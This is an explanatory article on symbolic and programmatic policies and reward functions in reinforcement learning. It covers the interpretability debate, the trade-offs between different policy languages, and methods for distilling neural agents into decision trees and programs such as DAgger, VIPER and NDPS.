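# Symbolic policies and symbolic reward functions as readable alternatives to neural agents

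## What symbolic policies and rewards are, and why they are proposed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, meaning one complete run of the task, and training is a search for a policy with a high return. (Most algorithms count distant rewards a little less than near ones.)

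In deep reinforcement learning, the policy, which is the rule for choosing the agent's actions, is a neural network. The network computes each action from the observations using adjustable numbers called weights. There are usually thousands or millions of them, and nobody can tell by looking at them what the agent will do. A symbolic policy is a rule for choosing actions written as a formula, a list of if-then rules, a decision tree, a state machine or a short program. A symbolic reward function is the rule that scores the agent, written in one of the same forms. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 54 works under policies that people can understand from their form, and another 34 under readable substitutes for an opaque policy.

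### A car in a valley

*Mountain Car*, a standard exercise in Gymnasium, a public library of test tasks, illustrates all the parts. A car starts at rest near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. The state is two numbers, the car's position (from −1.2 to 0.6) and its velocity (from −0.07 to 0.07). The three actions are to accelerate left, do nothing, or accelerate right. The engine changes the velocity by 0.001 per step, while gravity on the steepest part of the slope changes it by 0.0025, so the car cannot drive straight up and has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the flag or 200 steps have passed, so a return of −120 means the car took 120 steps.

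A neural policy for this task is large in proportion to the problem. Stable Baselines3's *DQN Agent playing MountainCar-v0*, a trained agent that anyone can download, has two hidden layers of 256 units each, which works out at 67,331 weights and biases (a bias is a constant added to a weighted sum). Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a policy for the same car that needs nine numbers. As network weights it looks like this:

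```
weights = [[ 0.969, -30.830],
           [-0.205,  22.592],
           [-0.763,   8.237]]
biases  =  [ 0.575,  -0.630,  0.054]
```

And as a few lines of code, with names in place of the indices:

```
left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
coast = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.630
right = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054
take the action with the highest score
```

A reader can work out much of the second version's behavior by hand. When the car is at rest at −0.5, the scores are about 0.09 for left, −0.53 for coasting and 0.44 for right, so the policy pushes right. When the car has rolled back to −0.6 with a velocity of −0.02, left scores 0.61 and right 0.35, so it pushes left. The left and right scores are equal when velocity = 0.044 × position + 0.013, and the policy switches between them on this line. It therefore roughly pushes whichever way the car is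 already moving, with a correction for position. A reader might not have guessed that at position 0, partway up the right-hand hill, it coasts once the velocity passes about 0.048.

The two listings hold the same nine numbers. The array is a single-layer neural network, and the code writes out what that network computes. Kohler and colleagues also show a third version, in which a script loads the policy from a saved file and calls it to get a prediction. The car would behave identically, but the script would not show how the policy chooses its actions. The distinction between "neural" and "symbolic" is therefore less sharp than it sounds. Much of the difference lies in how long the rule is and whether someone has written it out in terms a person knows.

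### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

One way to give people insight into a learned model is to restrict it from the start to forms they can follow. Another is to train whatever model performs best and explain it afterwards, which is usually called "post-hoc" explanation. The explanation might be a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the output, or a simple model fitted to the complicated model's outputs.

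The best-known argument for building readable models comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the opaque model completely, people could discard the model and use the explanation instead. An explanation that people need alongside the model must therefore differ from it somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and people do not know in which cases.

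Two models can give the same answers using different inputs, so matching answers do not show that the models work the same way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race affected the fitted model's output, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which correlate with race, and that the fitted model could not show which explanation was correct.

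"Must be wrong" is a little too strong, because an explanation can be incomplete and still true. A proof that a network never pushes the car left beyond a certain position, for example, would be true but explain very little of the network. The dilemma applies to explanations that offer a full substitute for the model, as simple fitted models usually do.

Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. On data with a few meaningful features, she says, simple models tend to do about as well as complex ones, and people who can read a model find and fix mistakes in the data. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and reading the results and reprocessing the data brought larger gains. Her argument is much weaker for agents that take the pixels of a game screen as input than for agents that take meaningful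 features such as position and velocity.

Defenders of post-hoc methods mostly accept that the explanations are approximate but argue that they can still be useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that people also rely on human experts whose stated reasons do not match the mental process behind their judgements. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw saliency maps. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) recommends refining these methods and validating them systematically. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes the debate as ongoing, with many negative results. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) restates Rudin's position for language models, arguing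 that ordinary training optimises prediction without tying an explanation's variables to that prediction.

The medical reply seems right about medicine, but it applies less well to an agent that acts by itself. A radiologist looks at every image and can overrule the machine, while nobody reviews each of an agent's steps before it takes them.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, applied the argument to reinforcement learning more cautiously. They knew of no general method that made deep reinforcement learning transparent and kept its performance. They also acknowledged that a given task might have no good, short, rule-based policy, and called for a way to determine this in advance. Their example was a program that drives a simulated racing car, from Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. Rudin and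 colleagues describe its performance as slightly worse than the neural network's. That description is reasonable for the easier of the two training tracks, where the program's lap took 13% longer, but it understates the gap on the harder track, where the lap took 45% longer.

This program also exposes an ambiguity in the idea of readability by construction. Verma and colleagues found the program by imitating a trained network, a method called distillation, so Saulières lists it as a surrogate and Rudin and colleagues count it among post-hoc approximations. Yet the program itself drives in the races. Where it disagrees with the network it may lose time, but it cannot be a wrong description of the policy driving the car, because it is that policy. If the network drove and the program only described it, the 90% objection would apply in full. Whether such a program is readable by construction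 or a post-hoc approximation therefore depends on whether people use it or the network to drive, and a paper's method section does not always make that clear.

### Four claimed benefits

Most of the reasons researchers give for symbolic policies go back to Verma and colleagues. People can read such a policy more easily than a neural network, and standard tools for proving properties of programs apply to it. The limits of the policy language also steer the search towards rules that should carry over to new situations. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) repeats these three reasons. A fourth, that people can edit the policy, was added later. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had people without expertise in the method repair flawed programs by hand. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues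 (2024) included "editable" in the title of their paper, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*.

Each of these is an empirical claim. That a policy has the form of a program does not establish any of them.

The racing car's acceleration program uses two of its 29 sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, the program steers the engine-speed reading towards 0.44; otherwise it aims for 0.40. This is much easier to read than a network with layers 600 units wide, but someone who has never met a feedback controller will not understand it from the page. How many people would understand it, and how quickly, can only be learned by testing them. Kohler and colleagues raised this objection in the 2024 work, writing that "Transparency is not enough." Verma and colleagues wrote that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments"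 and called their policies "human-readable by construction". Eight years later, *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs that choose among scheduling heuristics, still argues from the design and leaves studies with human subjects to future work. One condition in its program adds five weighted features, under two-letter abbreviations, to a constant.

Reading a policy may also lower people's confidence in it, which is not a defect. Rudin and colleagues point out that a readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, rather than creating trust.

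Formal checking is attractive because a proof covers every state within stated bounds, including states that nobody tested. It is still unclear whether the properties that can be proved are the ones that matter. Verma and colleagues proved limits on the car's control outputs, but noted that these limits were of little use because the simulator clips the outputs anyway.

Editing a policy takes more than being able to read it. In the valley policy, raising the constant 0.054 makes the car push right in more states, and anyone can calculate which ones, but finding out whether the car then reaches the flag sooner takes a simulation. A small language can help a policy generalise because it leaves less room to memorise the quirks of the training tasks, but it may also lack the rule that a new task requires. The evidence on generalisation is still disputed. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization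 Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) re-examined several of the standard comparisons and criticised the choice of tasks.

### Simulatability

"Readable" needs a more precise definition before anyone can test it. This field mostly borrows the idea of simulatability from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in which Lipton (2016) criticized papers for calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. For a policy, that means working out by hand which action it takes in a given state.

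Lipton noticed that this covers two abilities, following a single decision and taking in the whole model, and that a person may have one without the other. In a balanced decision tree with 128 leaves, following one decision takes seven yes-or-no tests, but knowing everything the tree might do means reading all 127. With the linear valley policy, following one decision means reading the whole model, since each decision uses all nine numbers, in six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons. The downloadable network needs 66,816 multiplications for one decision.

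Lipton denied that trees, rule lists or linear models are interpretable in themselves, because interpretability depends so much on a model's size. A deep enough tree or an unwieldy enough rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts from the same complaint, that decision trees extracted from trained agents are explicit but often far too big to understand.

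An advantage of simulatability is that it can be measured. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the correct answers. There is no agreed protocol, though. Instead of testing people, Kohler and colleagues (2025) use running time as a proxy for the effort of following one decision and file size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

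The definition leaves out two things. The first is whether the inputs mean something to the reader. Lipton treats this separately as decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The second is how actions combine over time, a problem specific to agents. A classifier gives a single answer, whereas the car's policy chooses up to 200 actions in a row, each of which changes the state from which the next is chosen. A reader who can work out any single action by hand may therefore still not know whether the car will get up the hill.

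### Readable rewards and unreadable agents

Symbolic reward functions address a different problem, which is that a task's own reward may give an agent too little guidance. In the valley task, the reward is clear but not very helpful, because an agent that has never reached the flag gets −1 at every step whatever it does. Engineers often write a denser reward, with some credit for speed or height, but this takes expertise and can change which policy is best. A neural network can generate the extra reward without that expertise, but it adds several thousand opaque parameters. In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) try an approach between these two. They evolve small formulas that turn observations into a reward, and train agents on the result. One formula they print, for the game PixelCopter, has 22 operations, compared with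 5,634 parameters in their neural baseline, though they say they cannot claim that the formula is interpretable.

Even when the reward is a readable formula, the agent that learns from it and acts is still a neural network. Reading the formula shows what training encouraged, and a badly chosen reward is easier to spot there than in the finished agent's behaviour. But it doesn't show what the agent learned. Agents can learn shortcuts that rely on coincidences in the training tasks, which Kohler and colleagues (2024) give as a main reason for wanting the policy itself to be readable. In Mountain Car, for example, the reward is just −1 per step, but the network that Stable Baselines3 trained on it has 67,331 parameters. A reader can't tell from the reward what that network would do if the car started high on the left-hand slope, where no training episode begins.

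Sheikh and colleagues suggest that symbolic rewards lend themselves to formal verification. That may be true, but verifying the reward only proves how the agent's steps are scored, so any guarantee about which steps it takes would require verifying the policy.

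## Choosing the language a policy is written in

Before searching for a symbolic policy, researchers have to decide what counts as one, usually by choosing a domain-specific language, a small language made for one kind of task. Its grammar lists the building blocks, such as sensor readings, numbers and actions, and the ways of combining them. A search can find only policies that the grammar allows, so the choice of language limits how well the agent can do. It also determines how many candidates there are to search through and what a reader has to understand in the final policy.

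### Formulas, rules and trees

The plainest language is algebra. de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024), in *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming*, evolved formulas that control simulated machines. One machine is an oscillator, a swinging mass that the controller has to push to a target position and hold there. When the controller can see both position and velocity, through some noise, their best simple formula is:

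```
force = target - 0.61*velocity
```

The formula for controlling the swinging mass does not use its position. A constant force shifts the point where the mass comes to rest, and the velocity term damps the swinging, so the formula makes sense to anyone who remembers some mechanics. The formula for cooling a chemical reactor is only slightly longer but much harder to understand. It sets the coolant control to T_c⁴/T*³ − T_r, where T_c is the temperature of the cooling jacket, T* the target temperature and T_r the temperature of the reactor. It is unclear why a fourth power should work.

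A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the agent tries in order, with a default at the end. Verma and colleagues print a very short one for Mountain Car, the car in the valley. With names in place of their sensor and action numbers, it is:

```
if position < 0.2498 and velocity > 0.0035:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

The rule as printed can't be right. It pushes against the car's motion, so the car never builds up speed. The car creeps a little way up the right-hand slope and hovers near −0.39, far short of the flag. Every episode would return −200, whereas Verma and colleagues report averages of −108 and −144 for two versions of their method. Most likely a misprint reversed the second inequality. With "velocity < 0.0035", the rule pushes left until the car is rolling right and then pushes right, which works. Someone who knows the task can catch this error in a minute or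 two.

In a decision tree, the result of each test determines which test comes next. Each test in an ordinary tree compares one input with a threshold. Acrobot, for example, is a task in which a two-link arm hangs down and has to swing its tip above a line, and Verma and colleagues' policy for it is a tree with one test. The motor pushes in the positive direction if the upper link is turning faster than 0.1357 in the negative direction, and in the negative direction otherwise.

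In an oblique tree, a test compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold. The same paper's policy for CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, uses such a test. The policy adds up the cart's last few positions, subtracts the pole's angular velocity, and pushes the cart left if the result is above zero.

Oblique tests help when the right action depends on two inputs jointly. The nine-number valley policy from the last section, for example, switches between left and right along a slanted line in position and velocity. An oblique tree can represent that line with one test. An ordinary tree has to approximate it with a staircase, and staying within 0.005 of the line takes eight steps, or 15 tests. Each of those tests is simpler than the slanted one, so it isn't obvious which tree people would understand faster.

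### Programs with loops

Programs with loops can give different actions for the same inputs, unlike a tree or formula that uses only the current inputs. The most common test bed for them is Karel, a robot on a grid that was invented for teaching beginners to program. It has five actions (move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, pick up a marker) and five yes-or-no perceptions (clear in front, clear to the left, clear to the right, marker here, no marker here). The language combines these with "while", "if", "if-else" and "repeat" (0 to 19 times). Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) note in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* that this language leaves out variables and subroutines, which the original Karel language had.

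Trivedi and colleagues found this program for a task in which the robot climbs a staircase to a marker:

```
while there is no marker here:
    turn right
    move
while the right is clear:
    turn left
    move
```

The robot alternates between turning right and moving until it stands on a marker. By then the task is over, so the second loop does not contribute to the climb. In open space, four rounds of the first loop would take the robot around a small square, back to its starting point. A reader needs both the map and the program to see that the robot climbs.

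A decision tree with the same perceptions cannot reproduce even this. One of the five perceptions is the opposite of another, so together they distinguish at most 16 situations, and the tree has one action for each. If the robot's surroundings look the same after a turn as before it, the tree keeps turning the robot, whereas the program moves on to its next line. Carvalho and colleagues treat the current place in the program as the policy's memory.

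Loops don't guarantee that a program is short or sensible. One of Trivedi and colleagues' programs for placing a marker in each corner of a room contains more than two dozen right turns in a row, although every four turns leave the agent facing the way it started. The same language can also express both general and narrow solutions. "While the front is clear, move" crosses a room of any size, whereas "repeat 9 times: move" fits only a room of one particular size.

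### Switching between controllers

The language that Verma and colleagues designed for TORCS, a car-racing simulator, starts from standard engineering. A PID controller keeps a reading close to a target, as cruise control does with a car's speed. It calculates the error, which is the target minus the reading, and adds up three terms:

- The proportional term is a constant times the current error, so a bigger error gets a bigger response.
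- The integral term is a constant times the sum of recent errors, which corrects a small error that won't go away.
- The derivative term is a constant times the latest change in the reading. It pushes against the change, to stop the controller from overshooting.

A program in this language is either one PID controller or an if-then-else that chooses between programs. Its conditions are weighted sums of the latest sensor readings, which "and" and "or" can join. Here is the acceleration program from the last section in full, with the part that both branches share written once:

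```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

acceleration =  3.97*(target - engine_speed)
             +  0.01*(sum of the last five values of target - engine_speed)
             + 48.79*(previous engine_speed - engine_speed)
```

Under the acceleration formula, the policy presses the accelerator harder the further the engine is below its target speed, and a tiny bit harder still if the engine has been below that speed for a while. The policy eases off if the engine is already speeding up.

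If the car is on the centre line and its engine speed has climbed by 0.001 per step to 0.420, the proportional term is 0.079, the integral term 0.001 and the derivative term −0.049. These give an acceleration of about 0.03, and the integral term hardly matters. On the easier track, the same method found a program of the same shape with the constants 0.95, 5.02 and 43.89. In that program, a steady error contributes about 26 times as much through the integral term as through the proportional term. A reader who skipped the numbers would not notice how differently the two programs respond.

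*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le et al., 2019) makes such programs much shorter by treating the controller as a library function. Each branch becomes a single call such as PID(RPM, 0.45, 3.54, 0.03, 53.39), which lists the sensor, the target and the three constants. The shorter form only helps readers who already know what the function does.

### State machines

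Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, wrote policies as state machines. A state machine is always in one of a few modes. Each mode has its own simple rule for acting, and conditions on the inputs determine when the machine switches to another mode. Their main example gets a car out of a tight parking space between two others:

```
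FORWARD-LEFT    speed  2.4, steering  0.35
    gap in front <= 0.31       ->  BACK-RIGHT
    sideways position <= -1.13 ->  FORWARD-RIGHT

BACK-RIGHT      speed -2.0, steering -0.09
    gap behind <= 0.33         ->  FORWARD-LEFT

FORWARD-RIGHT   speed  1.6, steering -0.35
    angle <= 1.58              ->  stop
```

The car edges forwards and backwards until it has moved far enough sideways, then pulls out and straightens up (1.58 radians is almost exactly a right angle, the direction of the lane). In a tighter space, it repeats the back-and-forth more times. Halfway between the two parked cars, the right move could be either forwards or backwards, and the current mode determines which. If several conditions hold at once, the machine takes the switch whose condition has the largest value, a rule the diagram doesn't show.

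The number of possible state machines grows quickly with the number of modes. Three modes have six possible switches between them, each of which may be present or absent, so there are 64 ways to connect them. Four modes give 4,096 ways and six give more than a billion, not counting the choice of conditions for each switch. Inala and colleagues recommend state machines only for tasks that need a few modes, and none of their policies has more than four. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) lets each mode do more by making it a whole Karel program.

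### Memory

The place in a Karel program, the last five readings in the racing program and the current mode of the parking policy are all forms of memory. A plain formula has none, which is a disadvantage when the agent cannot observe everything that matters. De Vries and colleagues showed this by hiding the oscillator's velocity. At any position, the mass might be moving towards the target or away from it. These cases need different forces, but a fixed formula gives the same force in both. The best formula they found was 0.75 × target − 0.11, which doesn't use the position. It scored −903, compared with −57 for the best formula when the velocity was visible.

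One remedy is to supply past readings as extra inputs, since two successive positions give a rough velocity. De Vries and colleagues object that this requires storing many observations, most of them irrelevant, which the search then has to sort through. Instead, they give the policy latent variables, numbers that it keeps and continuously updates. A differential equation sets how fast each one changes.

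A simple case shows how this can recover a hidden velocity. Let y be the observed position and let a latent variable a change at the rate y − a. Then a trails behind y. When y moves at a steady speed, the gap between them settles at exactly that speed, so a policy that keeps track of a can work out a velocity that it never observes. The policy that evolved for the oscillator is more tangled:

```
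force      = 0.45*(a1 + target)
rate of a1 = 2*a2 - force + target
rate of a2 = y - a2 - 0.99*force
```

The variable a2 lags behind the position in the same way, but it also depends on the force. This policy scored −63, a little better than the −73 of a neural policy with the same kind of memory. De Vries and colleagues count 21 symbols in this policy and 195 in the neural one.

They also describe the latent variables as transparent, which is more debatable. A reader can calculate the next step by hand, but has to analyse two linked equations along with the oscillator's to work out what a1 stands for. In the reactor policy, de Vries and colleagues interpret one latent variable as a scaling factor that settles at 2.92. It changes at the rate (2.92 − a1) × (u + 2.98), where u is the control signal, so the interpretation holds only while u stays above −2.98; below that, a1 moves away from 2.92.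 In a policy for Acrobot, two of the three latent variables have no effect.

Memory also makes the search harder, because each latent variable needs its own formula. When the oscillator's properties varied between trials, most runs with memory found policies that beat every memoryless policy, but some ended with policies worse than all the memoryless ones.

### Inputs that mean something

The racing program is readable partly because its inputs are engine speed and track position. A reader would learn almost nothing from the same program if its inputs were the brightness of two pixels. Formulas over raw images are also hard to find, as Zheng, Sharan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning*, because ordinary operators such as plus and times take only two numbers each. An Atari screen has 160 by 210 pixels, so a formula that used all of them would need at least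 33,599 such operators. Some researchers have used operators that reduce a whole image to one statistic, such as its skewness, but the resulting policies are hard to interpret.

Alternatively, the policy can be given a list of objects. OCAtari, for example, is a version of the Atari games that supplies the objects on the screen and their positions. In much of this work, researchers have to produce the list by deciding in advance what a "ladder" or a "door" is. People also defined Karel's perceptions. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a way to check conditions such as whether the front is clear, which is easy in a simulated grid and difficult on a real robot.

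Zheng and colleagues automate part of this work with an object detector, a neural network that learns without labels to separate moving things from the background. Their formulas use the features of these objects. This saves labour, but the policy's inputs now come from a neural network again. If the detector loses track of the ball, the formula will produce the wrong action even though the formula itself is correct, and reading it will not reveal the mistake. A person still has to work out which detected object is the ball.

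A policy's inputs affect its performance as well as its readability. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* argues that neural agents generalise much better when they get the same few inputs as the programs. Some of the generalisation credited to symbolic languages may therefore come from the choice of inputs.

*Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019) describes a trade-off between manual work and search. Policies in formal logic are easy to learn, but a researcher has to design every predicate (a yes-or-no property such as "next to a wall") by hand. A computer can generate programs from a small language, but finding even a moderately sophisticated one can require an impractically large search.

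### How quickly the possibilities multiply

A toy grammar shows why. An expression is position, velocity or the number 1, or any two expressions joined by + or ×. There are three expressions at depth 0. The expressions of depth at most d are those three plus every pair of shallower expressions joined by either operator, so their number is N(d) = 3 + 2 × N(d−1)². The table also gives counts for the statements of the Karel language and for the same grammar with the racing car's 29 sensors in place of position and velocity.

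| Depth | Two inputs | 29 inputs | Karel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30 | 5 |
| 1 | 21 | 1,830 | 480 |
| 2 | 885 | 6.7 million | 2.6 million |
| 3 | 1.6 million | 90 trillion | 72 trillion |
| 4 | 4.9 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 5.7 × 10²⁸ |

At a thousand simulations per second, testing every two-input expression takes 26 minutes up to depth 3 and about 155 years up to depth 4. De Vries and colleagues allow formulas up to depth 7. Carvalho and colleagues limit Karel programs to a height of 4 and a length of 45 symbols, and each search to a million program evaluations. Real languages also contain adjustable constants, so each expression represents a family of policies whose constants need tuning.

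The counts overstate the problem somewhat, because many expressions do the same thing. "Position + velocity" equals "velocity + position", and "repeat twice: move" equals "move, move". A search also doesn't have to test every program. It can start with one, change part of it, and keep the change if the return improves. This works well when similar programs earn similar returns, but in languages with loops and modes, changing one word can alter everything the agent does. Carvalho and colleagues point out that some simpler languages allow gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, while these more expressive ones generally need trial and error over whole programs.

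Researchers can also shrink the search by supplying part of the program's structure, which Verma and colleagues call a sketch. Their sketch limited the search to programs that switch between PID controllers. When they removed it and searched their full language, after twelve hours they had found no program that could finish a lap on either track. The method found the constants and the switching conditions, but people chose to use PID controllers.

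### What each language costs

| Form | Hard or impossible to express | Search | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Anything that depends on the past; abrupt switches | Manageable with few inputs | One line, but powers and products can be baffling |
| Rule list or ordinary tree | The past; slanted boundaries, except with many tests | Must choose an input and a threshold for every test | Each test is simple, but there may be far too many |
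| Oblique tree | The past | Gradient descent is possible | Fewer tests, each mixing several quantities |
| Karel program | Counting and storing values | Small edits can change everything | Familiar to programmers, who still have to trace it on a map |
| Switching PID controllers | Behaviour other than steering readings towards targets | Needs a sketch, then tuning of constants | Short for an engineer, obscure for others |
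| State machine | Tasks that need many modes | The number of possible connections explodes | Clear as a diagram with three or four modes |
| Formula with latent variables | Abrupt switches | One more formula for every variable | Single steps are easy, long-run behaviour is not |

Researchers can rarely know beforehand whether a language contains a good policy for a task. Certain grid worlds are an exception. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies policies made of a series of "do this until that" blocks, proves a result about what they can express, and gives an upper limit on how long they need to be. For racing cars and Atari games, researchers choose a language and search it for a good policy. If the result is poor, they can't easily tell whether the search missed a good policy or the language never contained one. Training a neural network on the same task at least shows what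 return is possible. When the network does something that the language cannot express, the difference is a representation gap, which more searching in that language will not close.

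## Distilling a trained neural network into a symbolic policy

Distillation starts with a neural network that already performs well, called the teacher, and fits a symbolic policy, the student, to its actions. Copying actions is easier than maximizing return. A return of −150 in the valley task doesn't show which of the 150 steps went wrong, whereas the teacher supplies an action to copy in every state. Distillation also makes it possible to use methods that cannot learn from rewards by themselves. CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees, needs only a table of inputs and right answers. It tries every input and threshold, keeps the test that best separates the answers, and repeats this within each branch.

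### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

The simplest form of distillation is behaviour cloning. The researcher runs the trained network for some episodes, records each state with the action the network took there, and fits the symbolic policy to these state-action pairs.

The table contains only states that the teacher reaches. A student that copies 99% of the actions will still eventually make a mistake, which can take it to a state the table doesn't cover, where further mistakes are more likely. Verma and colleagues describe a racing program that steers into a wall. The network never does this, so its laps contain no examples of how to get away from a wall.

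Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. They tried it on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros. It works like this:

1. Run the teacher and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a student to the table.
3. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
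4. Compute what the teacher would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the table.
5. Fit a new student to the whole table and return to step 3.

DAgger suits distillation because step 4, which is tedious for a human teacher, is easy to automate when the teacher is a network that can label a million states. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as behaviour cloning with an interactive loop, which makes the student robust to drifting away from the teacher's states. This works only if the student can represent the teacher's corrections. If a tree is too small, adding more labelled states mostly changes which mistakes it makes.

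### VIPER: weighting the states that matter

DAgger in its basic form treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use the teacher's knowledge of consequences to do better. Many teachers come with a Q-function, where Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following the teacher afterwards. V(s) is the return from following the teacher from the start. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives each state this weight:

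```
weight(s) = V(s) - min over a of Q(s,a)
```

The weight is the cost of the worst available action. CartPole, the pole-balancing task, pays 1 point for every step the pole stays up, so plausible (invented) values for two states might be:

| State | V | Q(push left) | Q(push right) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole upright and still | 150 | 150 | 149 | 150 − 149 = 1 |
| Pole tipping to the right | 150 | 5 | 150 | 150 − 5 = 145 |

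In the first state, the choice hardly matters. In the second, pushing left drops the pole within five steps.

VIPER runs the DAgger loop, but before fitting each tree it draws a new table from the old one, picking rows with probability proportional to their weight. Suppose the old table has 990 rows like the first state and 10 like the second. The dangerous rows are 1% of the old table but carry 1,450 of the total weight of 2,440, so they make up about 59% of the new one. CART then uses the tree's limited number of tests for catching the pole. Resampling also lets VIPER use CART unchanged. After the last round, VIPER compares the trees from all the rounds and keeps the best one.

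Weighting the loss changes the bound on how much return the student can lose through its mistakes. DAgger's bound grows with u × T × ε, where T is the number of steps, ε measures how often the student errs, and u is the most return a single wrong action can lose. With 200 steps and an ε of 1%, the bound is 2 points if a mistake can lose at most 1 point, but if a mistake can lose all 200 available points, the bound is 400, which is more than there is to lose. The bound for the weighted loss has no u, but the weights make ε larger, so it improves on DAgger's only when the student gets the critical states right.

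When the teacher has no Q-function, Bastani and colleagues instead use the log-probability the teacher gives each action. The weight then reflects how improbable an action is under the teacher's policy, which may differ from how much harm the action would do.

For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that earned the maximum score of 21. Plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to match it. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. The teacher played from the screen image, while the tree used seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, so a student need not have the same inputs as its teacher. On a version of CartPole, a tree with a single test earned a perfect return. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a 9,757-node tree scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

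A tree with 9,757 nodes is too large for a person to read, but Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can check them for safety properties, and size matters less for that. Kohler and colleagues (2024) note that a person can always trace the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but cannot work through a deep tree by hand. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together.

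### A good copy can be a bad policy

Bastani and colleagues also give a small example in which copying goes badly wrong. In a version with 19 squares in a row, the agent starts in the middle. A trapdoor one square before the left-hand end leads to a prize of 30, and the right-hand end has a prize of 29.5. Trying a move that isn't available ends the episode with nothing. The teacher walks left and drops through the trapdoor, but the student's language contains only two policies, "always go left" and "always go right".

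The policy "always left" matches the teacher's action on nine of the ten squares it visits, but then walks past the trapdoor and earns 0. "Always right" earns 29.5, although it matches the teacher on only one square out of ten.

Neither student can express "left, then down", which is the representation gap in this example. The example shows that the closest copy of the teacher in a limited language can be far worse than another policy in the same language that hardly resembles the teacher.

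Measuring the loss from the student's own action, V(s) − Q(s, student's action), solves the problem here. Bastani and colleagues prove that this loss, summed over the steps of the student's own episodes, equals the return that the student loses relative to the teacher. "Always right" loses only 0.5. But VIPER bases its weights on the worst action, because CART needs one fixed weight per row. In this corridor, the worst action forfeits everything in every square where the agent still has a real choice, so those squares all get a weight of 30, and weighted agreement would still favour "always left". The weight equals the loss from a wrong choice when there are only two actions, as in CartPole, but it can be a rough guide when there are more.

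### Fitting programs instead of trees

Programs have no equivalent of CART, so copying a teacher with a program requires a search. In 2018, Verma and colleagues used Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS) to find the racing programs described earlier. NDPS starts with a network already trained to drive and the sketch of switching PID controllers.

The network drives a lap, and NDPS records the sensor histories and the network's actions. It assembles a pool of programs whose outputs are close to those actions, races each of them, and starts from the one with the highest return. Then it repeats a loop:

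1. Race the current program, and add some of the situations it gets into, with the network's actions for them, to the record.
2. List programs with a similar structure, giving priority to shorter ones.
3. Tune their constants so that their outputs come as close as possible to the network's, and keep the closest program.
4. Race that program, and stop if the return has not improved.

Steering and acceleration are continuous, so NDPS adds up the distances between the network's actions and the program's instead of counting matches. If the network accelerates by 0.30 and 0.10 at two moments and the program by 0.25 and 0.20, the total distance is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* classes the method as imitation learning with DAgger, and step 1 does come from DAgger. NDPS uses return only to choose the starting program and to decide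 when to stop. Verma and colleagues found the results were quite sensitive to the starting program.

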